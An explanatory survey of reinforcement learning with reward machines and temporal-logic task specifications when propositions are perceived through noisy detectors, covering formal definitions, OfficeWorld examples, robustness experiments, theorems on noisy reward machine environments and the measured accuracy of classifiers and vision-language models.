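# Reinforcement learning when the reward depends on noisily perceived propositions

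## Rewards written over propositions

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which an agent acts in an environment, receives numerical rewards, and adjusts its behaviour to collect more of them. A programmer has to write the function that computes the rewards. One way is to define it over *propositions*, which are statements such as "the light is red" or "the agent is at the office" that are each true or false at a given step. Propositions make a task easy to state, but they require a component that works out from camera images or other raw data which propositions hold, and in most real settings that component makes mistakes.

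The standard model of the problem is the *Markov decision process* (MDP), which consists of a set of states $S$, a set of actions $A$, transition probabilities $p(s' \mid s, a)$, a reward function $r(s, a, s')$ and a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1. At each step the agent sees the state $s$, picks an action $a$, moves to a new state $s'$ and receives the reward. A *policy* $\pi(a \mid s)$ gives the probability of each action in each state. The *return* is the discounted sum $r_t + \gamma r_{t+1} + \gamma^2 r_{t+2} + \dots$, and the agent seeks a policy that maximizes the expected return. "Markov" means that the next state and the reward depend only on the current state and action.

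Many agents never see the state directly. In a *partially observable* Markov decision process (POMDP), the agent receives an observation that depends on the state but may leave out much of it. For example, a car's camera image of a junction is an observation that can miss part of the state, such as a cyclist behind a parked truck.

### Why some rewards need a memory

Many ordinary tasks do not fit a reward of the form $r(s, a, s')$. *LTL and Beyond* (Camacho, Toro Icarte and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of opening a freezer door, taking something out and closing the door again. The agent should receive the reward when it closes the door, but only if it has already opened the door and taken something out. If the state records only the door's position, it is the same after the agent completes the task as it is when nobody has touched the door.

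The tutorial *Specification-Guided Reinforcement Learning* (Jothimurugan, Bansal and colleagues, 2025) gives an even simpler example, in which the agent must go from $s$ to $t$ and then return to $s$. Halfway between them, the right direction depends on which leg the agent is on, but a reward that depends only on the current state and action can't distinguish the two legs. Rewards that depend on the history are called *non-Markovian*. A programmer can handle any single case by adding a variable such as "has already been to $t$" to the state, and reward machines do this systematically.

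### Reward machines

In *Using Reward Machines for High-Level Task Specification and Decomposition in Reinforcement Learning* (2018), Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues observed that somebody has to program the reward function anyway, so there is little reason to hide its structure from the agent. They proposed writing it as a finite-state machine that changes state according to which propositions are true and outputs reward.

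The cleanest definition comes from the longer treatment by Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues (2020), *Reward Machines*. Let $\mathcal{P}$ be a finite set of propositions. A *label* is the subset of $\mathcal{P}$ that is true at one step, so the set of possible labels is $2^{\mathcal{P}}$, the set of all subsets. A simple reward machine then has five parts:

- the machine states, a finite collection $U$;
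- the state $u_0$ in which every episode begins;
- the terminal states $F$, which end the episode;
- a rule for moving on, $\delta_u : U \times 2^{\mathcal{P}} \to U \cup F$, which gives the next machine state for each machine state and label;
- a rule for paying, $\delta_r : U \times 2^{\mathcal{P}} \to \mathbb{R}$, which gives the reward for the same pair.

In the general version, $\delta_r$ returns a reward function over $(s, a, s')$ instead of a number. This matters when, for example, the reward should also include a small penalty for the force a robot puts through its joints.

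The usual test case is OfficeWorld, a grid of 12 by 9 cells containing coffee machines, a mail room, an office, four marked locations and some decorations that break if the agent steps on them. In the Coffee task, the agent has to fetch coffee and take it to the office without breaking anything. The machine needs only two non-terminal states, $u_0$ ("no coffee yet") and $u_1$ ("has coffee"), and has two terminal states, $u_A$ for success and $u_R$ for failure. The coffee label moves the machine from $u_0$ to $u_1$, and the office label moves it from $u_1$ to $u_A$ with a reward of 1. A decoration label moves it from either non-terminal state to $u_R$ with no reward, and any other label leaves the state unchanged.

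Parac, Nodari and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Reward Machine Learning and Execution in Noisy Environments*, trace a short successful episode through this machine:

| Action | Cell reached | Label | Machine state | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (start) | (4, 6) | {} | $u_0 \to u_0$ | 0 |
| left | (3, 6) | {coffee} | $u_0 \to u_1$ | 0 |
| right | (4, 6) | {} | $u_1 \to u_1$ | 0 |
| down | (4, 5) | {} | $u_1 \to u_1$ | 0 |
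| down | (4, 4) | {office} | $u_1 \to u_A$ | 1 |

The agent stands on cell (4, 6) twice. It should go left the first time and down the second, because the machine state is different. Likewise, an agent that walks straight to the office gets no reward, because it produces the label {office} while the machine is still in $u_0$.

This is the whole trick, and it is easy to make exact. Let the *labelling function* $L : S \times A \times S \to 2^{\mathcal{P}}$ give the true label of each step. Now treat the pair $\langle s, u \rangle$ as the state. Its transition probabilities, as long as the task is still running, are

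$$p'(\langle s', u' \rangle \mid \langle s, u \rangle, a) = \begin{cases} p(s' \mid s, a) & \text{if } u' = \delta_u(u, L(s, a, s')) \\ 0 & \text{otherwise,} \end{cases}$$

and the reward is $\delta_r(u, L(s, a, s'))$. Nothing on either right-hand side refers to anything earlier than the current pair. So the reward, non-Markovian over $S$, is Markovian over $S \times U$, and the pairs form an ordinary MDP. Toro Icarte and colleagues note that any policy earns the same expected return in this enlarged MDP as in the original problem. Standard algorithms therefore apply with their usual guarantees, at the price of a larger state space: for the Coffee task, 216 pairs instead of 108 cells.

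A reward machine has finitely many states, so it can distinguish two histories only if a finite set of regular expressions can. This is enough for rewards based on sequences, loops, branches and "never do this" constraints, but not for rewards that require unbounded counting, such as one that depends on how many times the agent has visited a cell.

The visible structure also speeds up learning, often by a lot. After each real step, the agent can compute what the machine would have done from *every* machine state and also learn from those imagined steps. An agent that wanders into the office without coffee, for example, still learns how to get to the office. Toro Icarte and colleagues tested this on a simulated running robot that had to shuttle between two points. Using the imagined steps, the robot completed about nine laps per episode by the end of training, while the same learning algorithm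 without them had not beaten a random policy after 30 million steps.

### Writing the task as a formula

Drawing machines by hand gets tedious as tasks grow, and *linear temporal logic* (LTL) offers a more compact notation. LTL is a formal language for statements about order in time, which Pnueli introduced in 1977. It adds a few operators to ordinary "and", "or" and "not":

- $\mathsf{F}\,\varphi$, "eventually": $\varphi$ holds now or at some later step.
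- $\mathsf{G}\,\varphi$, "always": $\varphi$ holds at every step from now on.
- $\varphi\,\mathsf{U}\,\psi$, "until": $\psi$ holds at some point, and $\varphi$ holds at every step before that.

The Coffee task becomes

$$\neg\text{decoration} \;\mathsf{U}\; (\text{coffee} \wedge (\neg\text{decoration} \;\mathsf{U}\; \text{office})).$$

*Grounding LTL Tasks in Sub-Symbolic RL Environments for Zero-Shot Generalization* (Pannacci, Fanti and colleagues, 2026) uses the same pattern for a Minecraft-like game in which the agent must reach an egg, a pickaxe and a door in that order while avoiding lava. Formulas can also leave the order open. Camacho and colleagues write "collect wood and iron in any order, then use the factory" as $\mathsf{F}(\text{wood} \wedge \mathsf{F}\,\text{factory}) \wedge \mathsf{F}(\text{iron} \wedge \mathsf{F}\,\text{factory})$.

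We can turn a formula into a machine by rewriting it after each step so that it expresses only what remains to be done. For example, the simplified formula $\mathsf{F}(\text{coffee} \wedge \mathsf{F}\,\text{office})$ becomes $\mathsf{F}\,\text{office}$ after the label {coffee}. After a later {office}, nothing remains to be done, so the formula becomes "true". Empty labels change nothing. The original formula and $\mathsf{F}\,\text{office}$ correspond exactly to $u_0$ and $u_1$.

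This works for many formulas but not all. A formula is *co-safe* if, whenever the agent satisfies it, a finite stretch of history is enough to establish that, as with the Coffee task. It is *safe* if, whenever the agent violates it, a finite stretch is enough to establish that, as with "always avoid zombies". Formulas of both types translate into finite automata, as do all formulas in the variant of LTL for finite episodes, and attaching rewards to the automaton's transitions gives a reward machine. In the worst case, the automaton's size is doubly exponential in the length of the formula, though Camacho and colleagues report that existing translation tools work well in practice. "Visit the charging station again and again, forever" is neither safe nor co-safe, because no finite history can establish that the agent has satisfied or violated it. Jothimurugan and colleagues also present a proof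 that, for some tasks without a time limit, no discounted reward has the right optimal policy. A fixed time limit avoids this problem, because the agent can receive a reward of 1 at the end if it has satisfied the formula and 0 otherwise.

### What rests on the labelling function

A simple reward machine takes only the label as input and has no access to the grid, the camera or the joint angles. The labelling function therefore affects the reward, the update of the machine state, the policy (which takes the machine state as an input) and every imagined experience used to speed up learning. Whether a temporal-logic formula is true also depends only on which labels occurred and in what order.

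The labelling function is easy to write in OfficeWorld because it is a lookup table with 108 entries, which the programmer who drew the map can type in. A robot with a camera doing the same task has no such table. It needs a *detector*, meaning a sensor, classifier or pretrained model that estimates propositions from observations, and somebody has to connect the word "office" to the pixels that show one, which is called *grounding*. Grounding can be poor even when the task specification is flawless, and a proof that the formula captures the task does not rule this out.

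An agent can be unsure of a label for three rather different reasons.

**The sensor or classifier makes errors.** *Noisy Symbolic Abstractions for Deep RL* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2022) describes a self-driving car that loses reward for running a red light and has slush on its camera lens. Even a detector with a small error rate can be unreliable when the thing it detects is rare. Parac and colleagues give the example of a coffee detector that fires 99% of the time when coffee is present and stays silent 99% of the time when it is not. Only 2 of the 108 cells contain coffee, so false alarms from the other 106 reduce the chance that coffee is present when the detector fires to about 65%.

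An agent can be uncertain about a proposition because the relevant fact is out of view. In the Traffic Light environment of *Reward Machines for Deep RL in Noisy and Uncertain Environments* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2024), the agent has a single forward-facing camera and can drive in reverse. If it backs through the junction, it cannot see the colour of the light, so even with a clean lens and an excellent classifier it does not know whether it has just run a red light.

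**The agent does not know which propositions are true of which places or objects.** In *Joint Learning of Reward Machines and Policies*, Verginis, Koprulu and colleagues (2022) consider an agent in an unfamiliar building that does not know which room contains an office. The agent may know its exact position, but it lacks the map from positions to propositions.

These cases are worth separating mainly because their remedies differ. A better sensor helps with slush, but not the agent in reverse gear, which has to turn round or wait for the green light before it enters the junction. The agent in the strange building has to explore, but the office will not move, so what it learns on one visit stays useful. Real cases mix the three. Li and colleagues also describe a mining robot that cannot reliably tell gold from iron pyrite. Its detector is weak, and each cell has a fixed content that the robot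 does not know.

### From perfect labels to uncertain ones

The first reward machine papers assumed that the agent perceives propositions without error. In 2018 Toro Icarte and colleagues described propositions as high-level events "that the agent can detect", and in 2019 Camacho and colleagues assumed that the agent is given, or can detect, the truth of every proposition at all times. This was a reasonable simplification for work on exploiting the structure of rewards, but Toro Icarte and colleagues acknowledged in the conclusion of their longer paper that perfect detectors are unrealistic for many real problems. If a detector fails with a known probability, they wrote, "it is unclear what the next state of the reward machine should be".

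Work on reward machines with noisily perceived propositions dates from 2022. Verginis and colleagues had the agent estimate both the labelling function and the reward machine, keeping a probability for each proposition in each location. Li and colleagues assumed the machine was known and treated its current state as the hidden part of a POMDP. Their formulation also covered partially observed environments.

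Research on temporal-logic planning dealt with uncertain propositions earlier. According to Li and colleagues, Ding and colleagues (2011) handled propositions that hold only with some probability, while Ghasemi and colleagues (2020) and Cai and colleagues (2021) studied agents that infer initially unknown propositions by interacting with the environment. Nearly all of that work needed a state space small enough to list in a table, which rules out camera images.

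The two papers from 2026 address different unknowns. Parac and colleagues learn the machine from uncertain labels, while Pannacci and colleagues give the agent the formula and have it learn the grounding alongside a policy for many tasks at once. Pannacci and colleagues observe that most earlier work on such multi-task agents still relied on knowing the mapping from observations to propositions.

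## How labelling errors change the reward, and what the agent can know

Suppose the Coffee agent has a detector instead of its lookup table, and runs the same reward machine on the labels that the detector outputs. The true machine state still follows the true labels, but the agent's estimate of that state follows the detected labels. A single wrong label can make the estimate differ from the true state for the rest of the episode.

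### One wrong label in a Coffee episode

In the successful episode described earlier, the agent fetches coffee at (3, 6) and carries it to the office at (4, 4). Suppose the detector misses the coffee but gets everything else right.

| Cell reached | True label | Detected label | True machine state | Estimated machine state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (4, 6), start | {} | {} | $u_0$ | $u_0$ |
| (3, 6) | {coffee} | {} | $u_1$ | $u_0$ |
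| (4, 6) | {} | {} | $u_1$ | $u_0$ |
| (4, 5) | {} | {} | $u_1$ | $u_0$ |
| (4, 4) | {office} | {office} | $u_A$ | $u_0$ |

Although four of the five detected labels are correct, four of the five estimated states are wrong. The reward depends on who computes it. If a simulator or a human supervisor computes it from the true labels, the agent earns its reward of 1. If the designer has only the detector and computes the reward from its output, a correct delivery earns no reward, and the learning algorithm treats it as a failure.

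Now suppose the detector wrongly reports coffee on the starting cell. The estimated machine state changes to $u_1$, where a policy that has learned the task goes to the office. Two steps down, the detector correctly outputs {office} and the estimate moves to $u_A$. The reward computed from the detected labels is 1, although the agent has no coffee. The true machine is still in $u_0$ and gives a reward of 0.

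The agent computes each estimate from the one before, $\hat{u}_t = \delta_u(\hat{u}_{t-1}, \hat{L}_t)$, where $\hat{L}_t$ is the detected label. As Li and colleagues point out, a mistake at one step therefore carries into later ones. It persists until a label sends the true state and the estimate to the same state. In the Coffee machine, two labels do this: {coffee} takes both $u_0$ and $u_1$ to $u_1$, and {decoration} takes both to $u_R$. With an empty label or {office}, $u_0$ and $u_1$ still lead to different states.

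This makes a false coffee detection worse than a missed one. After a miss, the estimate is $u_0$, so the policy sends the agent back to the coffee cell, where a successful second detection corrects the estimate after two extra steps. If the miss had a lasting cause, such as steam on the lens, the agent may circle the coffee machine until time runs out. After a false detection, the agent has no reason to visit the cell where the estimate could be corrected. An estimate that reaches a terminal state by mistake can't recover, because terminal states have no exits.

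A small error rate per step can add up to a large one over an episode. If a coffee detector has a specificity of 0.99 and errs independently at each step, the chance of at least one false alarm over $k$ coffee-free steps is $1 - 0.99^k$, which is about 18% for 20 steps and 40% for 50.

### How much performance the errors cost

Nodari and Cerutti (2023), in *Assessing the Robustness of Intelligence-Driven Reinforcement Learning*, measured the damage caused by labelling errors. They gave agents correct, hand-written reward machines and trained the agents without noise using QRM, the standard version of Q-learning for reward machines, until they succeeded in every test episode. Then they corrupted the labels. At each step, with a probability they call the noise level, they picked one proposition in the label and replaced it with a random one, or deleted it if the random draw returned the same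 proposition. Most corruptions therefore produced both a missed detection and a false one.

They used two small grid worlds in which the agent sees only the room it is in. In CookieWorld, the agent presses a button, which makes a cookie appear in one of two other rooms, and then has to find and eat the cookie. In SymbolWorld, a symbol and sometimes an arrow in one room indicate which symbol to collect and where. Ten agents per world each played 1,000 episodes at zero noise, and the success rates with noise were as follows:

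| Noise level | CookieWorld | SymbolWorld |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100% | 100% |
| 1% | 98.28% | 99.91% |
| 10% | 84.24% | 99.30% |
| 30% | 61.35% | 96.58% |
| 50% | 45.18% | 92.87% |

Noise lowers the average only a little in SymbolWorld, but the failures there are more worrying than those in CookieWorld. Every failed episode in CookieWorld ran into the 500-step limit, whereas every failed agent in SymbolWorld collected the wrong symbol, for a reward of −1. Nodari and Cerutti explain that the machine's target is fixed when it reads the first label that contains the symbol and the arrow. If noise turns a club into a spade at that step, the machine moves to the state for "collect the spade", and the agent fails even if every later label is correct. Random noise rarely causes such a substitution at that step, which explains the small fall in the average. An adversary who could choose when the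 error occurs would cause failures far more often.

The reward lost to a given amount of label noise therefore depends on the structure of the machine and on how the environment behaves. The experiment also tends to overstate the loss, because the agents saw only correct labels during training and had no chance to learn precautions such as going back to check. It shows that a policy trained on perfect labels copes badly with wrong ones, but it doesn't test how well an agent could do if it trained with the noise.

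### Noise in labels, rewards and transitions

Wrong labels are easy to confuse with two other sources of randomness, because all three can give an agent at the office an unexpected reward.

The reward may be random. *Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Reward Machines* (Corazza, Gavran and Neider, 2025) keeps labels and transitions exact but has the machine draw each reward from a distribution, as when the price of ore varies with the market. The machine's transitions may also be random. *Learning Probabilistic Reward Machines from Non-Markovian Stochastic Reward Processes* (Velasquez, Beckus and colleagues, 2021) changes the Coffee task so that the coffee has a 10% chance of being weak, in which case the office rejects it and the reward is 0. The label {coffee} is correct whether or not the coffee is weak, but it no longer determines the next machine state.

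A new proposition might help with weak coffee, though a better coffee detector would not. If the designer adds "the coffee is weak" to the vocabulary, the machine becomes deterministic again, and the agent's problem becomes detecting weak coffee. Whether randomness belongs to the transitions or the labels is therefore partly the designer's choice.

Random rewards are the mildest of these problems, since the optimal policy depends only on their expected values and learning algorithms already average over many samples. Averaging doesn't correct label errors. If a detector regularly mistakes a brown cupboard for a coffee machine, the agent collects the same undeserved reward on every visit, and more data only reinforces its estimate that the cupboard is worth visiting.

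### The Noisy Reward Machine Environment

In 2024 Li and colleagues gave the problem a general form, which they call a *Noisy Reward Machine Environment*. It has four parts, $\langle \mathcal{E}, \mathcal{R}, L, \mathcal{M} \rangle$:

- $\mathcal{E}$ is a POMDP without its reward function.
- $\mathcal{R}$ is a reward machine.
- $L$ is the true labelling function. It determines the rewards, but the agent has no access to it.
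- $\mathcal{M}$ is the detector, a function from the history $h_t$ of observations and actions so far to an output $z_t$.

The detector's output can be a set of propositions, a probability for each label, or a probability for each machine state, and each form has its own method of tracking progress through the task. The policy $\pi(a_t \mid h_t, z_{1:t})$ uses the history and all the detector outputs so far. The true rewards are available only during training. This suits a robot that trains in a simulator, which can compute the true labels, and then works in a building where they can't be computed. It is still a strong assumption, and Li and colleagues suggest relaxing it in future work.

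They prove three theorems about this setting. The most basic is that the problem is equivalent to an ordinary POMDP whose states are the pairs $\langle s, u \rangle$ of environment state and machine state. "Equivalent" means that every policy for one problem has a counterpart for the other that behaves identically after the same history and earns the same expected return. The pairs follow the same transition rule as in the enlarged MDP for perfect labels. Only the observation rule is new:

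$$\omega'(o \mid \langle s, u \rangle) = \omega(o \mid s),$$

where $\omega$ gives the probability of each observation. What the agent observes depends on $s$ alone, so $u$ has become a hidden variable that it has to infer. Uncertainty about a proposition matters to the task only if it leaves the agent unsure of the machine state. Once the agent certainly has coffee, for instance, it can ignore every further doubt about where coffee is.

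The detector $\mathcal{M}$ is not part of this POMDP, so replacing one detector with another does not change the optimal behaviour (the second theorem). This holds even for a detector that always outputs "no coffee", because $z_t$ is a function of $h_t$, which the policy already has. A policy with a bad detector can, in principle, compute the good detector's output from $h_t$ and act on it.

Better sensors and detectors can still help in practice, because the theorem has two conditions. First, it covers only software that interprets observations the agent already receives. A new camera or coffee-scent sensor supplies new observations, which changes $\mathcal{E}$ and so changes the problem. Second, it assumes the policy can use the whole history. Many practical agents use only the current observation and the estimated machine state, and for them a bad detector can rule out the best policy.

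### When hiding the true labels matters

The remaining theorem compares this setting with one in which the agent also sees the true label after each action. The two problems are equivalent if the environment is fully observable, because the label is $L(s, a, s')$ and the agent sees $s$, $a$ and $s'$. A policy can therefore encode the right response to each label without receiving the label itself.

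An agent that knows its exact position in an unfamiliar building is in this situation, as long as the rooms stay the same from episode to episode. It may take a long time to learn where the office is, but under the optimal policy it walks there, and telling it the label at every step would not improve that policy. If the rooms were rearranged before each episode, the layout would become a hidden part of the state, and the labels would help.

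Under partial observability, hiding the labels can change what the best policy achieves. Li and colleagues prove this with an example that needs two small corrections. The environment has two states, $s^{(0)}$ and $s^{(1)}$. Each episode starts in one of them with equal probability and stays there. The observation is always the same, so it carries no information. The agent has two actions, and action $a^{(i)}$ earns 1 in state $s^{(i)}$ and 0 in the other. The proposition $A$ is true in $s^{(0)}$ and false in $s^{(1)}$.

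The first repair is to add a proposition $B$, "the agent chose $a^{(0)}$", because the reward machine reads only labels and $A$ alone does not determine whether the agent chose the right action. A machine with a single state can then give a reward of 1 for the labels $\{A, B\}$ and $\{\}$, and 0 for $\{A\}$ and $\{B\}$. The agent already knows its own action, so $B$ gives it no new information.

Without the labels, the agent can only guess, and it earns an average of 0.5 per step. With them, it learns the state from the first label and chooses correctly from then on. The second repair is to the first step: the label arrives after the action, so the first action is a guess in either case, and the agent does not quite earn 1 on every step as the published proof has it. Over $n$ steps without discounting, the expected returns are

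$$\frac{n}{2} \quad \text{without labels,} \qquad \frac{1}{2} + (n - 1) = n - \frac{1}{2} \quad \text{with labels.}$$

For ten steps, that is 5 against 9.5. No detector can close the gap, because the observations contain nothing to detect.

The example also depends on the agent not seeing its rewards after deployment. If it did, the first reward would identify the state as well as a label would. A designer who can supply true rewards after deployment should therefore consider giving them to the policy as observations.

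### Why a better detector still speeds up learning

The theorems are about optimal policies, which already reflect the environment's probabilities, but a real agent has to learn from experience. It could ignore the detector and train a recurrent network, which carries a memory from step to step, on the raw history. That network would have to learn what coffee looks like, that it must get coffee before going to the office, and how to reach both, from an occasional reward of 1. A good detector supplies the first of these, and a known machine supplies the second.

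In the experiments of Li and colleagues, an agent with memory but no access to the machine made little progress in any of four environments. The best of the agents that used a noisy detector learned about as fast as an agent with the true labels. Part of this speed-up came from extra supervision, because in the three larger environments the detectors had already learned from 2,000 episodes with true labels, and the memory-only agent got none of that data.

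There is theory behind the advantage of extra information in training. In some simple POMDPs, the number of episodes that any learner needs grows exponentially with the episode length $H$. Lee, Agarwal and colleagues (2023), in *Learning in POMDPs is Sample-Efficient with Hindsight Observability*, show that this barrier disappears if the learner gets to see the hidden states after each training episode. For $X$ hidden states, $Y$ observations and $A$ actions, their algorithm comes within $\epsilon$ of the best policy after roughly

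$$\frac{XYH^5 + XAH^4}{\epsilon^2}$$

episodes, leaving out logarithmic factors. Once the hidden states are visible, the learner can estimate the transition and observation probabilities by counting, where before it had to guess which observations came from which state. This does not carry over directly to a detector. True labels reveal the machine state but not necessarily the rest of the hidden state, and a detector's output may be wrong. The algorithm also assumes a planner that can solve the estimated POMDP, which is itself very hard in general.

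True labels can also help in training without becoming an input to the policy. Actor-critic methods train the policy, called the actor, alongside a critic that predicts the return and that the agent can discard after training. Ebi, Ernst and colleagues (2025) prove in *Informed Asymmetric Actor-Critic* that the critic may use any signal that depends on the state without biasing the estimated direction of improvement for the policy. True labels from a simulator are such a signal, and how much they help depends on how informative they are about future reward.

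### What the designer has, and what it permits

The choice of method depends first on which of four kinds of information a project has, and few have them all: true labels, true rewards, the task structure (the machine or formula), and a reliable signal that the episode has ended in success or failure.

An agent that has true labels and rewards but no reward machine can learn the machine from its own records, as in *Joint Inference of Reward Machines and Policies for Reinforcement Learning* (2019). In *Fully Learnable Neural Reward Machines*, Dewidar and Umili (2025) train an agent to learn both the grounding and the machine from raw observations and rewards, although in their experiments they gave it the correct number of symbols. Their method extends Neural Reward Machines, which learns the grounding from rewards when the machine is known.

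In *Ground-Compose-Reinforce*, Li, Klassen and colleagues (2025) drop the true rewards instead. The agent trains a detector on a fixed set of labelled episodes, and the detector's output then determines both the reward and when the episode ends. The false coffee detection described earlier would count as a success in such a system. A robot that plans from a model needs no rewards. The robot in *Motion Planning Under Temporal Logic Specifications In Semantically Unknown Environments* (2025) has a task automaton and a probability for each label in each place, and it searches for a low-cost plan over pairs of place and automaton state.

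Parac and colleagues' agent can learn the machine from noisy labels because it knows for certain when an episode has ended and whether it succeeded. They consider this reasonable where a supervisor, such as a human, can judge the outcome.

In the table, "training" means that the information is available while the agent learns, and "use" means that it is still available after deployment.

| True labels | True rewards | Task structure | End-of-episode signal | Methods this permits | Example |
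|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training and use | Follow from the labels | Known | Follows from the labels | Standard reward machine algorithms | Toro Icarte and colleagues |
| Training and use | Training | Unknown | Not needed separately | Learn the machine from exact records while training the policy | *Joint Inference of Reward Machines and Policies for Reinforcement Learning* |
| Training only, or none if a detector already exists | Training | Known | Not needed separately | Estimate the machine state with a detector and train a policy for the POMDP | Li and colleagues, 2024 |
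| Training only | Training | Known or unknown | Not needed separately | Give the labels to the critic and train a policy with memory | Ebi and colleagues |
| A fixed dataset before training | None | Known | None; the detector decides | Train a detector and compute the reward from its output | Li and colleagues, *Ground-Compose-Reinforce* |
| None | Training | Known | Not needed separately | Learn the grounding from rewards | Neural Reward Machines |
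| None | Training | Unknown | Not needed separately | Learn the grounding and the machine together from rewards | Dewidar and Umili |
| None; noisy labels only | Success or failure at the end | Unknown | Training, and it must be reliable | Learn the machine from noisy traces | Parac and colleagues |
| None; a probability for each label in each place | None | Known | Not needed | Plan over places and automaton states | *Motion Planning Under Temporal Logic Specifications In Semantically Unknown Environments* |

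## Building a detector and measuring its errors

A detector can be a physical sensor, a classifier trained on labelled episodes, or a pretrained *vision-language model* (VLM), which takes images and text and answers in text. These need very different amounts of labelled training data, but measuring any detector's error rate requires some labelled examples. Navasardyan, Danielyan and Davtyan (2026) observe in *FailBench* that robotics teams rarely check a VLM's error rate thoroughly before building it into a system.

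### Sensors, classifiers and pretrained models

A physical sensor works best when the proposition has a direct physical effect. A scale under the coffee machine can register a full cup in any lighting, and the designer needs only enough labelled trials to count its misses and false alarms. But each sensor covers only one or a few propositions, and some propositions, such as "the kitchen is clean", have no obvious sensor.

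Force and touch sensors can help detect events that a camera shows poorly, such as whether a peg has gone all the way into a hole. Robots can misjudge these events. In *How Visible Are Silent Manipulation Failures?* (2026), a simulated robot reported success in 500 episodes of a transfer task and 500 of an insertion task. These reports were false in 47.6% of the transfer episodes and 31.8% of the insertion episodes. The rates depend on how much the simulation varied object positions and friction, so they are not estimates for real factories.

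A classifier can be trained to detect any proposition that the observations reveal, but it needs many labels. Li and colleagues used 2,000 labelled episodes per environment, which came to 103,000 steps in Traffic Light and 3.7 million in a task where a robot car has to touch a pillar of a named colour. Some propositions still stayed uncertain, such as whether the car in Traffic Light had run a red light. To confirm that the cause was information missing from the observations rather than a shortage of data, they kept training the Traffic Light detector on fresh data while the agent learned.

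With less data, quality can vary a lot between propositions. Parac and colleagues trained linear classifiers on 1,000 random episodes of OfficeWorld and scored them by F1, which combines the share of detections that are correct with the share of true cases detected (1 is perfect). The average was 0.94 for coffee and 0.72 for the office. It was lowest, at 0.59, for decorations, which end the Coffee task in failure. With these detectors, even an agent with a correct hand-written machine learned a mediocre policy.

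A VLM is attractive mainly because it needs no labelled episodes for training, and a proposition can be added by writing another sentence. In 2024 Li and colleagues tested this approach with OpenAI's GPT-4o. They drew Traffic Light as a colour image of the grid and asked the model for the colour of the cell containing the agent. They then estimated the machine state from its answers in 100 test episodes. GPT-4o did nearly as well as their trained classifiers and much better than an untrained network. The result is encouraging, but the test was easy. The drawings were clean, the answer was one word, and no agent learned a policy from the output.

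The detector's errors also depend on how the designer words the question and handles an answer of "unknown". *From Pixels to Predicates* (2025) asks a VLM whether each proposition about named objects is true, false or unknown, and gives it the previous image, the previous labels and the last action as context. It then treats "unknown" as false. That is reasonable for "the cup is on the table", but it would be dangerous for "the car has just run a red light". If the VLM answered "unknown" whenever a car reversed through the junction, those violations would never be recorded.

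### How accurate vision-language models are

Researchers have extensively tested how well VLMs judge the proposition "the robot completed the task". Navasardyan and colleagues collected 2,197 recorded attempts from 14 public sources and had 13 VLM-based detectors judge them. They used *balanced accuracy*, the average of the share of successes judged correctly and the share of failures judged correctly, so guessing scores 0.5. Google's Gemini 3 Flash did best with 0.77, or roughly one wrong verdict in four if successes and failures are equally common, and GPT-4o scored 0.69.

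These averages cover a wide range. On one set of recordings the two best models scored 0.90 and 0.95, but on precise assembly tasks no model scored above 0.60. Navasardyan and colleagues explain that the models do well when they can judge success by which object moved, and little better than chance when success depends on whether two parts made contact. When the evidence was ambiguous, the models tended to answer "success", and more reasoning did not remove this bias. Cropping the video to the region that decides the outcome raised Gemini 3 Flash's score from 0.773 to 0.797. The cropping corrected 223 verdicts but made 160 correct ones wrong.

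The five detectors built specifically to detect robot failures did worse than expected, scoring between 0.50 and 0.63, although some have good results on their own data. *Guardian* (2025), for example, reports recognizing 91% of successful executions and 76% of failed ones on its own test sets. In FailBench, Guardian scored 0.85 on recordings from one of its own benchmarks and 0.50 on a set recorded with a different robot arm.

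One likely reason is how developers produce failures to train on. *I-FailSense* (2025) takes a recording of a successful task and pairs it with the wrong instruction, for example a different lifting task. This makes labels easy to produce, but it trains the detector to recognize a robot doing the wrong task, not one that attempts the right task and drops the object. A detector from that project scored 0.50 in FailBench.

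Fine-tuning can still work well when the test resembles the training data. *RoboJev* (Chen, 2026) fine-tuned an open VLM on 52,598 episode records and reports a balanced accuracy of 95.2% on 268 new episodes from a single robot model. The fine-tuned model takes about a quarter of a second per episode on one data-centre processor. A team with one robot and plenty of labelled attempts should expect much better results than the FailBench averages, as long as the robot, the camera and the tasks stay much the same.

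FailBench did not include the strongest models of autumn 2026, but two general vision tests covered recent models. *HumanSightBench* (Su, Lin and colleagues, 2026) contains 2,876 visual questions that people find easy. The best model, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, got 65.6% right when one correct answer in three tries was enough. It scored 65.4% on colour and 27.5% on counting. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) contains 544 simple questions, some with images and some without. The five best models answered 96% to 98% of them correctly on a single try, but their average fell to 85.8% when they had to be right consistently across repeated tries and close variants of a question. Visual perception accounted for 73% of all wrong answers, and extra reasoning helped much less on visual perception than on text.

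Both tests used questions chosen because they had caused trouble for models, so neither measures the error rate for "the light is red". The drop that Kelly and colleagues found is still relevant, because a reward machine needs an answer at every step, often about nearly the same image, and a model that is right in a quick trial may be wrong ten frames later.

### From a detection to a probability

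A detector's output becomes useful evidence once the designer knows how often it is wrong in each direction. The *sensitivity* $s$ is the probability that the detector fires when the proposition is true. The *specificity* $c$ is the probability that it stays silent when the proposition is false. The *prior* $q$ is the probability that the proposition is true before the agent looks at the detector, and the *posterior* is the probability afterwards. Bayes' rule connects them:

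$$P(\text{true} \mid \text{fires}) = \frac{s\,q}{s\,q + (1 - c)(1 - q)}.$$

With $s = c = 0.99$ and a prior of 2/108, this gives the 65% mentioned earlier for the coffee detector of Parac and colleagues:

$$P(\text{coffee} \mid \text{fires}) = \frac{0.99 \times \frac{2}{108}}{0.99 \times \frac{2}{108} + 0.01 \times \frac{106}{108}} \approx 0.65.$$

In 10,800 visits spread evenly over the grid, the agent is at a coffee machine 200 times, and the detector fires on 198 of them. In the other 10,600 visits, it fires 106 times by mistake, so only 198 of 304 detections are real. It is much more informative when the detector doesn't fire, because the probability that the agent is at a coffee machine is then about 0.0002.

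The prior has to match what the agent does. An agent that has learned to fetch coffee spends more time near the machines than a random walker does, so a prior that the designer measured on random episodes will be too low. If coffee is present on one step in ten, the posterior for the same detector rises to 0.92.

The same problem affects judgements of success while a policy improves. Suppose a detector has Guardian's rates on its own test sets, with a sensitivity of 0.91 for success and a specificity of 0.76:

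| Attempts that really succeed | Probability that a "success" verdict is correct |
|---|---|
| 10% | 30% |
| 50% | 79% |
| 90% | 97% |

Early in training, then, most of the successes that this detector reports would be failures.

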